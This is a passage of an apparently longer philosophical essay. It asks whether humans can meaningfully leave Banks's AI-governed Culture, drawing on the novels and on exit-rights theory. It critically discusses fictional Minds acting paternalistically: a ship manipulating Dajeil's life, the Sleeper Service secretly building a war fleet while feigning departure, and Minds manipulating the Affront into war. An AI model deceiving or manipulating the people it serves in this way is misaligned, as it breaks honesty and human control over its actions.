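Rescuing Linter would have defeated his purpose. Sawyer mentions another Culture ship, the *Xenophobe*, whose crew try out catching colds for fun. They can stop whenever they like, whereas Linter wanted a life in which he couldn't. If a Mind had always been ready to rescue him, he would have been doing the same thing as the *Xenophobe*'s crew, with higher stakes. A Mind that respects a choice like his must be willing to let him die of it. But he could take that risk only because the ship allowed him to, so he was still in its power even on Earth.

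The story is also told by interested parties. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* points out that the novella is presented as Sma's account, written after the events of a later mission, with the drone Skaffen-Amtiskaw as its fictional editor. By then Sma had moved from Contact to Special Circumstances. So a Culture agent reported the ship's explanation of why it let Linter go, and a Culture machine edited her report. Banks may have meant this mainly as a joke, but nobody outside the Culture gets to check the story.

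### Wrobik and the gun

The narrator of "A Gift from the Culture" (1987) calls himself Wrobik and has lived for eight years in Vreccis Low City, in a corrupt society fighting distant wars against aliens. He is sixty-eight, was born a woman and used to work for Contact, but he passes for a local man of thirty. He left because the Culture bored him, and because Contact's evangelical morality sometimes led it to start wars and assassinate people, which it was supposed to stop others from doing.

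Nobody appears to have given Wrobik permission to leave the Culture or made him give up his Culture body. He owes gambling debts to gangsters, who hand him a pistol that can bring down a starship but works only for people who are biologically of the Culture, as he still is. They want him to shoot down a ship carrying an admiral. He hears that a Culture ambassador will be aboard too and tries to get off the planet, but the gangsters seize his boyfriend, Maust. He fires, the wreck sets part of the city alight, and he runs off with the gun in his pocket.

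If Contact was supervising Wrobik, it did so badly. His genes gave him the kind of advantage that supervision is meant to prevent, and gangsters used them to kill possibly hundreds of people. Either nobody was watching him or whoever was watching did nothing. This makes him the best example in Banks's work of someone who gets away from the Minds, at least for eight years.

It doesn't make his case a good argument for leaving. By the end he is taking orders from men who will kill his boyfriend if he refuses, a far worse subjection than any he knew in the Culture. The exit reply relies only on his freedom to leave, and it would be unfair to blame the Culture for everything that happens to him afterwards. But if the point of leaving is to be free of other people's arbitrary power, it matters a good deal who holds power where he ends up.

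### Genar-Hofoen and Anaplian

Genar-Hofoen, a human member of Contact in *Excession*, prefers the company of the Affront to that of the Culture's people. The Affront are an expanding species who are systematically cruel to the peoples they rule and to their own females and junior males. Genar-Hofoen wants to live as one of them, and by the end of the novel he has an Affronter's body.

Genar-Hofoen gets his new form as a reward for visiting his former lover, Dajeil, and trying to settle matters with her. Some Minds want the *Sleeper Service*, an eccentric ship that has nominally left the Culture, to investigate a mysterious object, and the ship makes his visit a condition. Long before, he and Dajeil had each been pregnant by the other. He was unfaithful, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She then suspended her own pregnancy and has lived alone on the ship for forty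 years. After they talk, she decides to have the child, and he goes back to the Affront in his new form.

A defender of the Culture can say that a right to leave doesn't include a right to a new body, so the Minds could set whatever conditions they liked. That seems fair, but Linter also needed the Culture to alter his body before he could live as he wished, and he seems to have got this by asking, whereas Genar-Hofoen had something the Minds wanted. Genar-Hofoen's terms fit Banks's essay in one respect, since an Affronter's body gives him no advantage over other Affronters. But he has joined a society that the Minds interfere with. A group of them had just manipulated the Affront into stealing Culture warships, to provide an excuse for a war that would curb the Affront's cruelty.

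Dajeil's case is more troubling in some ways. She only wants to be alone and hasn't renounced anything. A Mind decides she would be better off reconciled with the man she attacked, and arranges for him to come. It turns out well, and she chooses to stay aboard when the ship sets off for another galaxy. Still, someone who withdraws from other people in the Culture can't count on the Minds to leave her alone if they think they know what is good for her.

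Djan Seriy Anaplian, the heroine of *Matter* (2008), leaves the Culture only temporarily, but her trip shows who controls an enhanced body. She was born a princess in a backward kingdom and became an agent of Special Circumstances. When her father dies, she wants to go home. As Martín Alegre recounts in *The Culture Against Patriarchy* (2021), she must first lose most of her enhancements, because the Culture is on delicate terms with the civilisation that oversees her planet. "You're gelding me," she tells her superior, Jerle Batra. Then Special Circumstances decides it wants her to investigate something there, and Batra agrees to have her combat systems switched on again. When she says she will also arrest the man who has seized power at home, he reminds her that she is only one Culture citizen and doesn't make its foreign policy.

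Anaplian reflects that an agent is, "in a disquietingly real sense", owned by Special Circumstances. Xide Hyrlis, the agent who brought her to the Culture, later left the service and seems insane when he reappears. Martín Alegre thinks Special Circumstances may never have stopped watching Hyrlis, or Hyrlis may only imagine that it still does. This is weak evidence about ordinary people who leave, because human governments also watch their former spies, for much the same reasons.

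All these people except Dajeil are known to have worked for Contact or Special Circumstances, and none of them starts from a quiet life on an Orbital. They had seen other societies before they chose one. Gurgeh, the game-player, is more typical of the Culture's citizens. When *The Player of Games* opens, his longest time away from his home Orbital has been a single cruise thirty years earlier. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Culture traps its citizens in "a sugar bowl they don't even realise they are in". Linter and Wrobik did notice, and they left. But their jobs had already taken them outside the Culture, so their cases don't prove that Gurgeh's neighbours would notice.

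Linter leaves because he wants necessity, Genar-Hofoen because he wants livelier company, and Wrobik because he is bored. None of them leaves to escape rule by the Minds. Wrobik comes closest to the powerlessness charge when he objects to Contact's wars, but he complains about what Contact did, not about having no vote on it.

### Refusing enhancement and staying

People who like the Culture but don't want its enhancements can stay and be human-basic. Banks writes that "Nothing in the Culture is compulsory," although he puts this in brackets in a passage about death and funerals.

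The tolerance looks genuine. When Anaplian first arrives, the perfect bodies around her puzzle her, but she then learns that some people choose to look ugly or even deformed. Batra has had his brain moved into a small spherical bush made of tubes and wires. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the novels, Norman argues that Minds and drones are also free to perform no function for the Culture. One drone in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) spends centuries in a remote desert building sand sculptures.

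Most people in the Culture receive their alterations long before they could refuse them. Thousands of these changes are present in every cell, and among other things they make people significantly more intelligent than their basic human inheritance would have. A Culture native's right to refuse is therefore mostly a right to have alterations removed, as Linter did.

Being born with enhancements one didn't choose may not be much of a grievance. Nobody chooses their genes, and few people would complain that their parents had spared them an inherited disease. Someone who disapproves of the drug glands can leave them unused. Increased intelligence is a harder case, because a woman who wonders whether she would rather have been born without it has to use it to think about the question. It also isn't obvious that Culture medicine could remove it and leave her the same person.

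It is also unclear whether parents may refuse enhancement for a child. Banks counts depriving a child of education as maltreatment, and in cases of maltreatment people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help. He doesn't say whether withholding a good immune system would count. Most readers would probably find it easier to defend an adult who had her own immunity removed than a parent who kept it from a baby.

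Anaplian is unusual because she was old enough to be asked whether she wanted enhancement. Before leaving home she had one treatment, to thicken her bones, and then she declined all further changes for her first two years on an Orbital. After that she switched on her drug glands and began to collect treatments "as one might accumulate jewellery". She spent a year as a man, then changed back. Nobody seems to have hurried her. She is the best evidence in the novels that the Culture respects a refusal, and that a person who refuses may well change her mind after living there for a while.

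Refusal makes almost no difference to a person's power relative to the Minds. The usual alterations make people healthier and happier, but they don't give anyone power over a Hub. A human-basic woman has one vote, like everybody else. In *Look to Windward*, the Hub can talk individually to every human and drone on its Orbital at the same time, whether or not they are enhanced. She may depend on the Hub a little more than her neighbours do, because they can recover from wounds that would kill her.

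Adding enhancements doesn't make humans equal to the Minds either. Special Circumstances gave Anaplian the ability to sense distortions in space, and combat systems powered by a small antimatter reactor in her skull. She felt "like a god", but Special Circumstances later switched the systems off. If even she can't bargain with the Minds as an equal, her neighbours in the Culture have very little power to lose by giving up their drug glands.

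Alan Jacobs noticed in The New Atlantis that the Minds are surprised fairly often by other civilisations. He inferred that they can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much less good at managing anyone else. If he is right, someone without drug glands might be slightly harder to manage. But most of that predictability must come from language and upbringing, and a human-basic person on an Orbital has had both. Moving away would probably make her less predictable than surgery would.

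Giving up her terminal would also do more than giving up her glands, because the Minds hear her through it. She would have more privacy, but it would also be riskier, since nobody may hear her if she falls off a cliff. Culture stories in which things go wrong tend to start with somebody leaving a terminal behind, as older stories started with somebody straying from the path in the woods.

### Why Contact keeps watch

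Contact has a good reason to supervise people who leave. Someone who grew up in the Culture could do terrible things on a planet of farmers who never agreed to that risk. The would-be emperor is reason enough for some supervision, and Wrobik shows what can happen without it. Real governments restrict the export of weapons, and some stop known child abusers from travelling abroad, but few people conclude that these governments are holding every emigrant captive.

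But protecting the hosts doesn't explain everything Banks shows. The *Arbitrary* wanted to know whether Linter was mad. He meant to live on Earth without his enhancements, so his sanity mattered much more to him than to Earth, and the ship was protecting him from himself. The Culture also doesn't hold its own agents to the rule against unfair advantages. Before Hyrlis took Anaplian away, he was secretly helping her father modernise the kingdom, which the overseeing civilisation forbade. Banks even says Contact employs a few of the apparently antisocial people who want to leave, especially in Special Circumstances.

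Even if Contact supervises leavers to protect their hosts, it still has power over them, just as a parole officer with kind motives can still send a man back to prison. Under Banks's terms, Contact decides for itself when and how to interfere, which is the kind of power Pettit objects to. Contact could protect the hosts just as well with less discretion, for example by saying in advance what would make it step in, or by letting somebody else judge whether a particular leaver had become dangerous.

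How much this matters depends on why a person left. A woman who wants to live where her neighbours need her can do that with Contact watching, and she may never notice. Leaving does less for a woman whose objection was to living at the Minds' discretion. She will have new neighbours and perhaps a vote that counts, but Contact still decides whether she can go on living there undisturbed. According to the exit reply, she can escape the Minds' power by leaving, but on these terms she mostly can't.

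### What the stories can prove

Banks told *Strange Horizons* that he first thought of the Culture as a one-off solution to a plot problem. He had an ultimate warrior, Zakalwe, and wanted him on the side of the good guys, so he invented a society "basically on the side of the angels" to employ him. He had decided that the Culture was good before he worked out how it treats people who leave, so it would be circular to cite the *Arbitrary*'s decency to Linter as evidence that powerful AIs would let people go.

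The stories are more useful for testing a principle. They show that "anyone may leave" doesn't cover cases where a ship has to decide whether a man is mad, or where gangsters find a use for an emigrant's genes. Linter's case also shows that a person can be free to go while somebody else has the power to stop him. Linter is fictional, but the example only has to be possible.

The cases of Linter, who dies, and Wrobik, who becomes a killer, can't show how leaving the Culture usually turns out. Banks chose them because they made good stories. Even if many others had left and lived contentedly, he would have had little reason to write about them.

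## Groups that break away from the Culture

People who leave the Culture as a group do better than those who leave alone, because a group can take its ships, homes and machines with it. The breakaway groups are together called the Ulterior, and the best known are the Peace Faction, the Zetetic Elench and the AhForgetIt Tendency.

### Pacifists, explorers and hedonists

The Peace Faction broke away over the war with the Idirans, a religious empire whose expansion did not directly threaten the Culture. Most of the Culture wanted to stop the Idirans, partly because people would have felt useless if they had let the expansion continue. The minority that voted against fighting stayed neutral, and after the war many of its members preferred to stay outside as long as the majority would not renounce force in future. Banks says that only fragments of the faction remain, but that they are rather large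 and include millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems. If two hundred of those Orbitals held five billion people each, a tenth of what a finished Orbital can hold, they would hold a trillion people in total.

The Culture seems to have let the Peace Faction go without a fight and without trying to get back the ships it took. These are much better terms than individuals get when they leave, but Contact supervises individuals mainly to protect the people they join, and the Peace Faction did not join anyone.

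Since the ships and habitats voted as units, some people must have been outvoted. A pacifist whose Orbital voted for war, or a supporter of the war whose Orbital seceded, had to move or go along with the decision. Humans on ships may have had little influence. Banks says that a starship's unity of mind and structure limits the votes that can work on board, so most ships probably took the side their Minds preferred.

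The secession of Orbitals is probably the best evidence in Banks's work that ordinary citizens have ever decided something important. If the Culture's usual rule of one vote per citizen applied, the Hub had a single vote among billions, and an Orbital could secede only if a great many humans and drones wanted it to. A critic could still point out that these citizens discussed the war over an information network that uses the Hub as its switchboard and library.

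The Zetetic Elench broke away from the Culture over how to treat strangers. Contact usually has some idea of improving the civilisations it meets, whereas the Elench in *Excession* explores in the hope of being changed by what it finds. It kept its ships and their Minds and remains roughly the Culture's technological equal. The two stay on friendly terms, and ships from both investigate the object that gives the novel its title.

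Banks wrote very little about the AhForgetIt Tendency. Its members seem to be hedonists who find even the Culture too earnest. He doesn't list what they took with them, and the Culture appears to have been quite relaxed about their leaving.

None of these groups has a clear border with the Culture, which, Banks writes, "kind of fades out at the edges". A few very old habitats and some of the hollowed-out asteroids have marginal status, and not everyone has the genetic changes that most clearly identify a Culture human. Some ships become Eccentric, meaning they have turned a bit odd and belong to the Culture only partly. Others take a sabbatical from their duties. People can leave and rejoin, or declare themselves to be, say, 80 per cent Culture.

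Partial membership lets people leave while giving up much less. A pacifist on a Peace Faction Orbital can reject the Culture's wars and keep its medicine, and she can presumably still visit her cousins. But partial membership also makes it harder to say which parts of the Culture a person has left. Another woman might call herself 80 per cent Culture because she dislikes Contact's meddling, while the Hub of her Orbital still runs her transport, factories and communications. Dissociating herself from the Culture's foreign policy does not reduce the Hub's power over her.

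### Banks's argument from life in space

Banks thought that space would favour breakaways, and he derived the Culture from this idea. He argued that on a planet, power depends on territory, and a state can surround a rebellious district and cut it off. A habitat in space has to supply itself with nearly everything to survive, so a distant government has very little to withhold from it. If the habitat also has engines, the government may not even be able to surround it.

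The government could still attack, since the vacuum outside and the complicated life support inside make a habitat easy to wreck, but it would lose the habitat's output. It might destroy one habitat anyway to frighten the others. Banks thinks this would usually backfire. If a government rounds up and kills a hundred rebels in a large population, he says, it will face two or three hundred by the end of the day. He expects the rulers to win some of these contests, and says this is the stage at which it is easiest to argue that things could have turned out quite differently. But he assumes that the opportunity will keep recurring and that one rebel victory will be enough.

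The last step is the least convincing. Rebels who have won once can lose later, and a government that wins thoroughly enough may never face another revolt. Banks makes an exception for the most dedicatedly repressive regimes, where killing rebels might work. A Hub would be well placed to run such a regime because it could watch every inhabitant all the time.

The argument also works differently once the Culture exists. A state that depends on taxes from its habitats has an economic reason to keep them and not to destroy them. The Culture has no such reason, because it can make whatever it needs without any particular Orbital. This explains why it would not bother to keep the Peace Faction, but if it ever saw the faction as a threat, the prospect of losing a few hundred Orbitals would do little to stop it from destroying them.

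Banks also predicts that people in the habitats would never forget how much they relied on one another, because they would all die if the machinery failed. Over generations, this would change how they treated property. They would share things at home while dealing casually with other habitats. He sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", and thinks it would happen in the long run whatever economic system the settlers started with.

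### Cockell on who controls the air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell starts from the same vacuum and mutual dependence but expects a much worse result. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he argues that such lethal surroundings will require more safety regulation than people have ever needed on Earth, even near the poles. People who depend so heavily on one another are also easy to control, and the things that normally restrain tyranny on Earth are weaker or absent in space. Cockell even thinks settlers would need so many laws and political safeguards to protect their freedom that these would become a kind of despotism themselves.

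Oxygen is the clearest example. According to Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell worries that a despot could control a settlement's people through its one central oxygen plant. Banks's argument doesn't account for this. A fleet outside a habitat can threaten to smash it, but its owners would lose the habitat by doing so, while whoever runs the air supply from inside can threaten a single family and lose nothing.

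Self-sufficiency isn't much help against a ruler of this kind, and it may make things worse. In *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny*, Cockell lists the isolation and economic self-reliance that space encourages among the conditions in which tyranny grows. The self-sufficiency that makes a habitat hard to besiege also makes it hard for neighbours to put pressure on a ruler who turns cruel.

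Charles S. Cockell is more hopeful in *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022). He no longer presents tyranny as the likely result, though he thinks settlers should plan as if it were. He argues that closely interdependent communities tend towards conformity and regulation, citing evidence from Israeli kibbutzim to Scottish islands. He accepts that central authority is inevitable in a settlement, and even good for it, because anarchy would be disastrous where the environment can kill everyone at once. His remedies include democratic deliberation, free trade, and engineering that splits vital supplies such as oxygen into separate modules.

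Banks and Cockell could both be right about the same habitat, because Banks is mainly concerned with how a habitat can get free of a distant government, and Cockell with how the people inside can stay free of whoever supplies their air. A habitat might break away from an empire and soon be controlled by its own chief engineer.

The Mind of a Culture ship is both the ship and its chief engineer. Banks told Strange Horizons that a ship is not there for anyone to command in the manner of *Star Trek*. Passengers who fall out with the Mind can get off, but they can't take the ship from it, because the ship is its body. The Mind can leave the Culture whenever it likes and keep everything it needs. Banks says that each of the Culture's largest ships knows everything the Culture knows and can do anything that anyone can do anywhere in it. His argument about secession therefore works almost perfectly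 for the Mind of such a ship, but Cockell's description fits the people on board better.

An Orbital has about twenty times the surface area of Earth, and its air is open to the sky behind walls usually some five hundred kilometres high, so a Hub couldn't suffocate one village by closing a valve. But it could stop the village's transport and deliveries and fail to pass on its calls, which would be enough for most purposes. Banks says that a Hub sometimes only helps to run an Orbital's systems, so the residents of some Orbitals may be less dependent on the Hub than others.

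No Hub in the books treats a village like this, and Minds have less reason to than Cockell's despots do. A human tyrant usually wants labour, money or obedience, and a Mind has no obvious use for any of them. That makes tyranny less likely, but it doesn't give the villagers any means of resisting it. Cockell's engineering would give them some, and the equivalent on an Orbital would be transport, factories and communications that the residents could run themselves if they fell out with the Hub.

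### Leaving with the Minds

The main problem with replying that humans are free to leave is that the breakaway groups take Minds with them. Every Culture starship above the interplanetary class has a Mind, so the Peace Faction's millions of ships presumably include millions of Minds, or nearly that many. Its Orbitals also have Hubs. The Elench's ships explore the galaxy under Minds too.

Suppose a woman objects to living in the power of the Mind that runs her Orbital, so she moves to a Peace Faction Orbital. If she also objected to belonging to a society that fights wars, moving solves that problem. But another Hub Mind will now run her transport and look after her health, and it will be no easier to resist or replace than the one she left.

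A defender could answer that a choice of custodians is worth having. Somebody who dislikes her doctor can find another one, and she doesn't usually complain that she still needs doctors. Minds vary a good deal in temperament, so a person who finds her Hub overbearing might get on well with a different one. This is a good answer to a complaint about a particular Mind, but the woman in the example objects to depending on any being so much more powerful than she is. A patient is also better off than she is in one respect, because other humans can investigate a bad doctor and stop him from practising.

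Even the Culture's founders had help from AIs when they left. Banks writes that AIs began to cooperate with them at around the time they moved into space, when the main task was to survive there. Those early machines were far less capable than a modern Mind, so the founders may have been more equal partners with them than humans have been since. Their example shows that people can leave a state and take helpful machines with them, but nobody in the Culture's later history seems to have gone back to such limited machines.

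None of the breakaway groups that Banks describes is a community of humans who kept Culture technology but did without Minds. Perhaps nobody wanted to try it. That would support the Culture's defender, because people who quarrel with the Culture and still choose to bring Minds along must think well of them. Another possible explanation is a custom, mentioned in *Excession*, that anything the Culture builds above a certain level of capability must be given a mind of its own. This protects machines by preventing anyone from owning a highly intelligent one as a slave. It also means that humans can't leave with a very powerful ship that has no will of its own unless they break the custom or find somebody else to build the ship.

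The nearest thing in the books to a high-technology human society without Minds is the Gzilt, in *The Hydrogen Sonata*. They helped to plan the Culture and then declined to join it at almost the last moment, so they are not a breakaway group. Contributors to the fan encyclopaedia at Fandom describe them as roughly the Culture's technological equals, with ships that run on a virtual crew thinking at high speed instead of a single Mind. Everybody in Gzilt society has a military rank from birth. (The Morthanveld, another advanced civilisation, restrict what AIs may do, but they aren't human.)

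The Gzilt show that in Banks's universe a humanlike people can hold its own beside the Culture without handing its ships to superintelligent AIs. But they do this by uploading their crews' minds into the ships and speeding them up. Someone who stayed in her body would still be much slower than the crews, though she might be able to join them. She would also have human rulers to worry about. In the novel, Banstegeyn, a leading politician, orders the destruction of one of his own people's regiments because it has learned an embarrassing secret about the Gzilt holy book. At the end, 99.9 per cent of the Gzilt depart for higher dimensions, so hardly anyone is left to run ships this way.

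### The *Sleeper Service*

Someone who wanted to escape Special Circumstances in particular might look for a ship that had given up on the Culture. In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service*, one of the Culture's largest ships, appears to have done so, and Dajeil has lived alone aboard it for forty years.

The *Sleeper Service* has been working for Special Circumstances all along. It has secretly built 80,000 remotely controlled warships inside its hull, and it reaches 233,000 times the speed of light by joining their engines to its own. It brings the fleet to the mysterious object, which the Affront are trying to seize with stolen Culture warships. Afterwards it sets out for another galaxy, so it may really be leaving this time.

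The ship is therefore a poor example of the Culture's tolerance, although a participant in *Trying to defeat the Culture* offered it as one. For most of the novel, it has only pretended to leave. Dajeil's position is more worrying, because she had chosen a ship that looked completely retired but was a hidden arsenal. If she could live on board for forty years while it secretly built a fleet around her, a human who visits a breakaway habitat has little hope of finding out whom its Mind works for.

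*The Culture*, a page on the fan-written wiki All The Tropes, remarks that much of Special Circumstances seems to consist of characters who insist that they don't belong to it or that they oppose the Culture altogether. This may be an exaggeration, and the novels follow Special Circumstances so closely that readers meet far more of its agents than a Culture citizen would.

The *Sleeper Service* gives us no reason to think that most breakaways in the Ulterior are fakes, but it does mean that we need evidence of independence that a fake could not easily produce. Suppose that a hundred ships have broken away and that five of them secretly work for Special Circumstances. All hundred will look independent, because the five would be useless as secret agents if they didn't. If we pick a ship at random, the chance that it is an agent is 5 per cent, and it is still 5 per cent after we see that the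 ship looks independent.

### The Peace Faction as evidence of tolerance

The Peace Faction provides some evidence of that kind, and it is the defender's best example. Its members left just before a major war and took an enormous number of ships with them. Early in the war, the Idirans overran star systems and many Orbitals while the Culture was still converting its forces for combat. Special Circumstances might have planted a few agents among the neutrals, but it would hardly have staged the whole secession, because doing so would have deprived the Culture of ships when it needed them most.

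The Culture also had every excuse to treat the faction badly. Real governments at war seldom let part of the navy declare itself neutral and sail away, and they have executed people for much less serious acts. After the Culture won, it had a vast, experienced fleet, and it could have forced the many former members who had refused to help to rejoin, or made their lives difficult. Instead, Banks says, some came back, but many stayed out and still have their ships and Orbitals. A defender can fairly say that few human states have ever been this tolerant.

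The Peace Faction is still only one case. When Strange Horizons asked Banks how much conflict there had been in the Culture's history, he said there had probably been a lot but that he had never worked it out. The Peace Faction was also easy to tolerate in some ways, because its members were pacifists who shared most of the Culture's values and objected only to its use of force. Explorers who want strangers to change them and people who mainly want more fun are similarly easy to tolerate. A breakaway group that wanted to conquer its neighbours would presumably have met a different response.

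The Peace Faction also had Minds to negotiate for it and ships fast enough to escape danger, so unlike Linter on Earth, it wasn't wholly at the majority's mercy. Its survival is therefore good evidence of how Minds treat other Minds that disagree with them, but weaker evidence of how they would treat humans who wanted to leave without any Minds.

A harder test would be an Orbital whose people voted to keep their homes and dismiss the Hub. Banks never describes such a vote. Hubs usually carry out what residents vote for, so the residents would probably have to ask theirs to remove itself. A kind Hub might agree, and might even spend a few years teaching them to run the Orbital. If it refused, they could all move to another Orbital, but that one would also have a Hub.

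## Testing whether the option to leave is real

The Peace of Augsburg, which settled a religious war in Germany in 1555, let each prince choose the religion of his territory and gave subjects who disliked his choice a right to emigrate. They first had to pay off their debts to him, which could be more than they would ever own. The political philosopher Brian Barry discusses this in a chapter reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003). He compares Augsburg with modern defences of closed religious groups. Supporters of these groups often stress that members may leave, but tend not to insist that members must really be able to.

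Debt is only one thing that can make a right to leave worth very little. A person's upbringing may have left her unable to want to go. She may have to give up too much to leave, or have nowhere decent to live afterward. Her rulers may also be able to withdraw the option whenever they like. We can test the Culture on each of these four points.

### Growing up able to want to leave

The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued for realistic rights of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In a passage that Ben-Porath (2010) quotes in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Okin says that a person's right to leave the group she grew up in must override any right of the group itself. But she also thought that girls in many traditional groups could hardly use this right, because they got less schooling than their brothers, married young, and learned from infancy that a good woman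 obeys. So the people with the most reason to leave were often the least able to, and some could barely imagine leaving.

A girl on an Orbital is in almost the opposite position, and nobody marries her off. Her education is most intense for her first thirty-five or forty years, about a tenth of a Culture lifetime, and Banks describes the society that provides it as self-consciously rational and sceptical. She learns that people elsewhere live differently, and that they are no less intelligent or morally worthy than she is.

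The political theorist William Galston proposed four conditions for a right to leave. People must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be fit to take part in at least one other way of life. McAvoy, in *There Are No Housewives on Star Trek*, uses evidence from people who left Anabaptist communities to argue that insular groups cannot meet these conditions. The Culture is far less insular and easily meets the conditions about knowledge and assessment.

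It does less well on fitness. At forty, the woman from the Orbital has probably never earned a wage, paid rent, obeyed a law or been seriously ill. She could learn to cope with all of these, since she is clever and has three centuries left to live, but her education has mostly prepared her for life in the Culture.

Her lessons may also be slanted. Banks writes that the Culture must regularly remind people of suffering elsewhere, because otherwise it would sink into decadence. Although the reminders are true, a child who hears about other societies mainly as places where people suffer may never think of them as places to live, only as places to help. Human schools do much the same when they teach children about poor countries.

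Some human communities let their young people try the outside world before committing to stay. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) discusses *rumspringa*, the Amish custom of releasing children from the church's rules at sixteen. For a year or more they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to join the church as adults. The trial is limited, because most Amish children leave school at about fourteen and a year outside doesn't qualify them for a profession such as engineering. But it gives them a time to decide and some experience to base the decision on. A Culture equivalent might be a year on another civilisation's planet without a terminal. Banks mentions nothing like this, and a cruise isn't equivalent because a Mind runs the ship.

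Marain, the language that the Minds designed, is the best reason to doubt that Culture people form their wishes freely. It has a single personal pronoun for women, men, drones and Minds, so a speaker who wants to complain that machines rule humans can't use pronouns to tell the two apart. This is a minor obstacle, since English speakers can complain about machines even though "they" also refers to people. Most linguists also doubt that the grammar of a real language limits thought very much. Banks gives Marain more influence in the novels, but Gurgeh's thinking changes when he speaks another language for long enough. The influence therefore seems to fade when a speaker stops using Marain, which usually requires leaving the Culture.

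All parents shape what their children want, and few people think this makes the children's later choices unreal. But on Earth, different parents teach different things. One family may teach its daughter never to leave the village, while another down the road teaches its son to get out as soon as he can. In the Culture, one design has influenced trillions of people for thousands of years, and the designers' omissions affect nearly everybody. Mixed households, long lives and the varied temperaments of the Minds must restore some of the variety.

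Barry would object that none of this affects whether people have the opportunity to leave. He is arguing against the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who holds that something is an opportunity for you only if you have the cultural disposition to take it. Barry points out that the word "opportunity" goes back to Portunus, the Roman god of harbours. When wind and tide were right, sailors had the opportunity to leave port. If a religious omen persuaded the crew to stay, they passed up an opportunity they still had. In the same way, members of a sect that forbids every book except the Bible can still walk into a public library.

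This seems right about the word, and a contented woman on an Orbital does have the opportunity to leave. But the exit reply also depends on her living under the Minds by choice. If the harbour master had invented the omen, the sailors would still have been free to sail, but he could hardly have cited their staying as proof that they liked his harbour. The Culture does much better on formation than the groups Okin had in mind, and probably better than most countries. The remaining doubt is about the Minds' part in shaping what people think of the Minds.

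### What leaving costs and who imposes the cost

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry sorts the costs of leaving a group into three classes. Some are intrinsic, as when a woman who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer take communion as a Catholic. Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom; her friends from the parish may stop calling, for example. External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, such as a Catholic baker sacking her for leaving. Barry thinks the state can't do anything about intrinsic costs and should tolerate associative ones, but ought to prevent external costs or ensure that she is compensated. In the reprinted chapter he says that people who leave, or whom the group expels, must not suffer "gratuitous losses".

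A person who leaves the Culture inevitably stops being a member of it. Her friends may lose touch with her, but nothing in Banks suggests they would shun her, and many would probably want to hear about her life elsewhere.

The loss of Culture technology is harder to classify. Someone who leaves for a village on a farming planet loses some of it simply by moving, because the village has no Hub or vacuum tunnels. But she also loses things she could have taken with her. The Culture's factories don't need conscious machines, so a group of emigrants could take a factory and a store of medicines without taking a Mind. Only the Culture's rule about technology stops them, so the Culture imposes that part of the loss.

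It may also be gratuitous, depending on what they would take. A factory that can make weapons would be dangerous on a planet where people fight with bows, but a drug for the emigrant's own heart would endanger no one. The drug would give her an advantage over neighbours with bad hearts, but it could harm them only by making them envious.

Her lifespan can make the rule awkward. She might leave at a hundred, with perhaps 280 years ahead of her, for a planet where most people die by seventy. If she keeps her body, she will outlive her new neighbours' great-grandchildren, and people there may take her for a witch. If Contact insisted on altering her body first, she would lose more than two centuries of life.

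Communal property raises a similar problem on Earth. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give former members of a Hutterite colony any share of its assets. The Hutterites hold their property in common, so these people left with nothing after years of farm work. A Culture emigrant has a weaker claim in one respect, because machines made the Culture's wealth and she didn't. Her claim is stronger in another respect, because the Culture could equip her for life with a negligible share of its wealth, while a colony that paid out every member who left might go bankrupt.

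Most of her losses, however, come from the Culture being such a good place to live. People who leave a happy marriage or a rich country have losses of this kind too, and neither the spouse nor the country wrongs them by being hard to give up. Ben-Porath cites the view of Jacob Levy, another political theorist, that a culture people can leave without losing anything isn't a culture at all. So the Minds aren't to blame for most of what she loses by leaving.

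How much the Culture offers its people still affects what we can infer from their staying. Imagine an employer who pays three times the usual wage and reads all his employees' letters. He wrongs nobody by paying well. But if none of them quits, we learn only that they value the wage more than their privacy. An employee who stays because she needs the money for her son's treatment hasn't accepted that her employer is entitled to read her letters.

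The Culture likewise offers long life, safety and plenty together with government by Minds, and nearly everyone accepts the combination. To find out what people think of the Minds' power, the Culture would have to offer them the same goods without that power. The Minds might not be able to separate the two completely, because somebody has to design the medicines. They could presumably supply many of the goods through unconscious factories, but Banks doesn't show them trying.

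### Somewhere worth going

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes two people who make choices but don't have enough options to live autonomously. A man has fallen into a pit and can't get out. He has food and, once he gets used to the place, no pain, but he can only decide things like when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her choices are momentous, but she can think only about staying alive. Raz concludes that an autonomous person needs a variety of options, some of which matter in the long run, and that she mustn't have to base all her choices on survival.

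Some critics think that life in the Culture is a more comfortable version of life in the pit. Heath comes close to this view in *Why the Culture Wins*, where he argues that work gives most people their main sense of achievement, and that hobbies can't replace it because a person could stop one at any time and it would make no difference. This overstates the case. Friendship is optional too, but ending one matters a great deal to the friend. People in the Culture raise children, fall in love and spend decades mastering difficult games, all long-term options that the man in the pit lacks.

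Some places an emigrant could go are more like the island. On a planet with the technology of medieval Europe, a stranger without land or relatives would spend much of her time worrying about food and safety. If every alternative to the Culture were like that, she could still leave, but the option would hardly count in the Culture's favour. An advanced civilisation that let her in would offer her a fuller life.

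The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to enter another. Michael Walzer defends this difference in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) on the grounds that a person who arrives asks the existing members to take her in, while a person who leaves asks nothing of anyone. The right to divorce likewise doesn't include a right to marry whomever one likes. Phillip Cole, in *Philosophies of Exclusion* (2000), thinks liberals can't consistently treat leaving and entering so differently. A divorced person can stay single, but on Earth nobody can leave one state without entering another, so a person whom every other state refuses can't use her right to leave.

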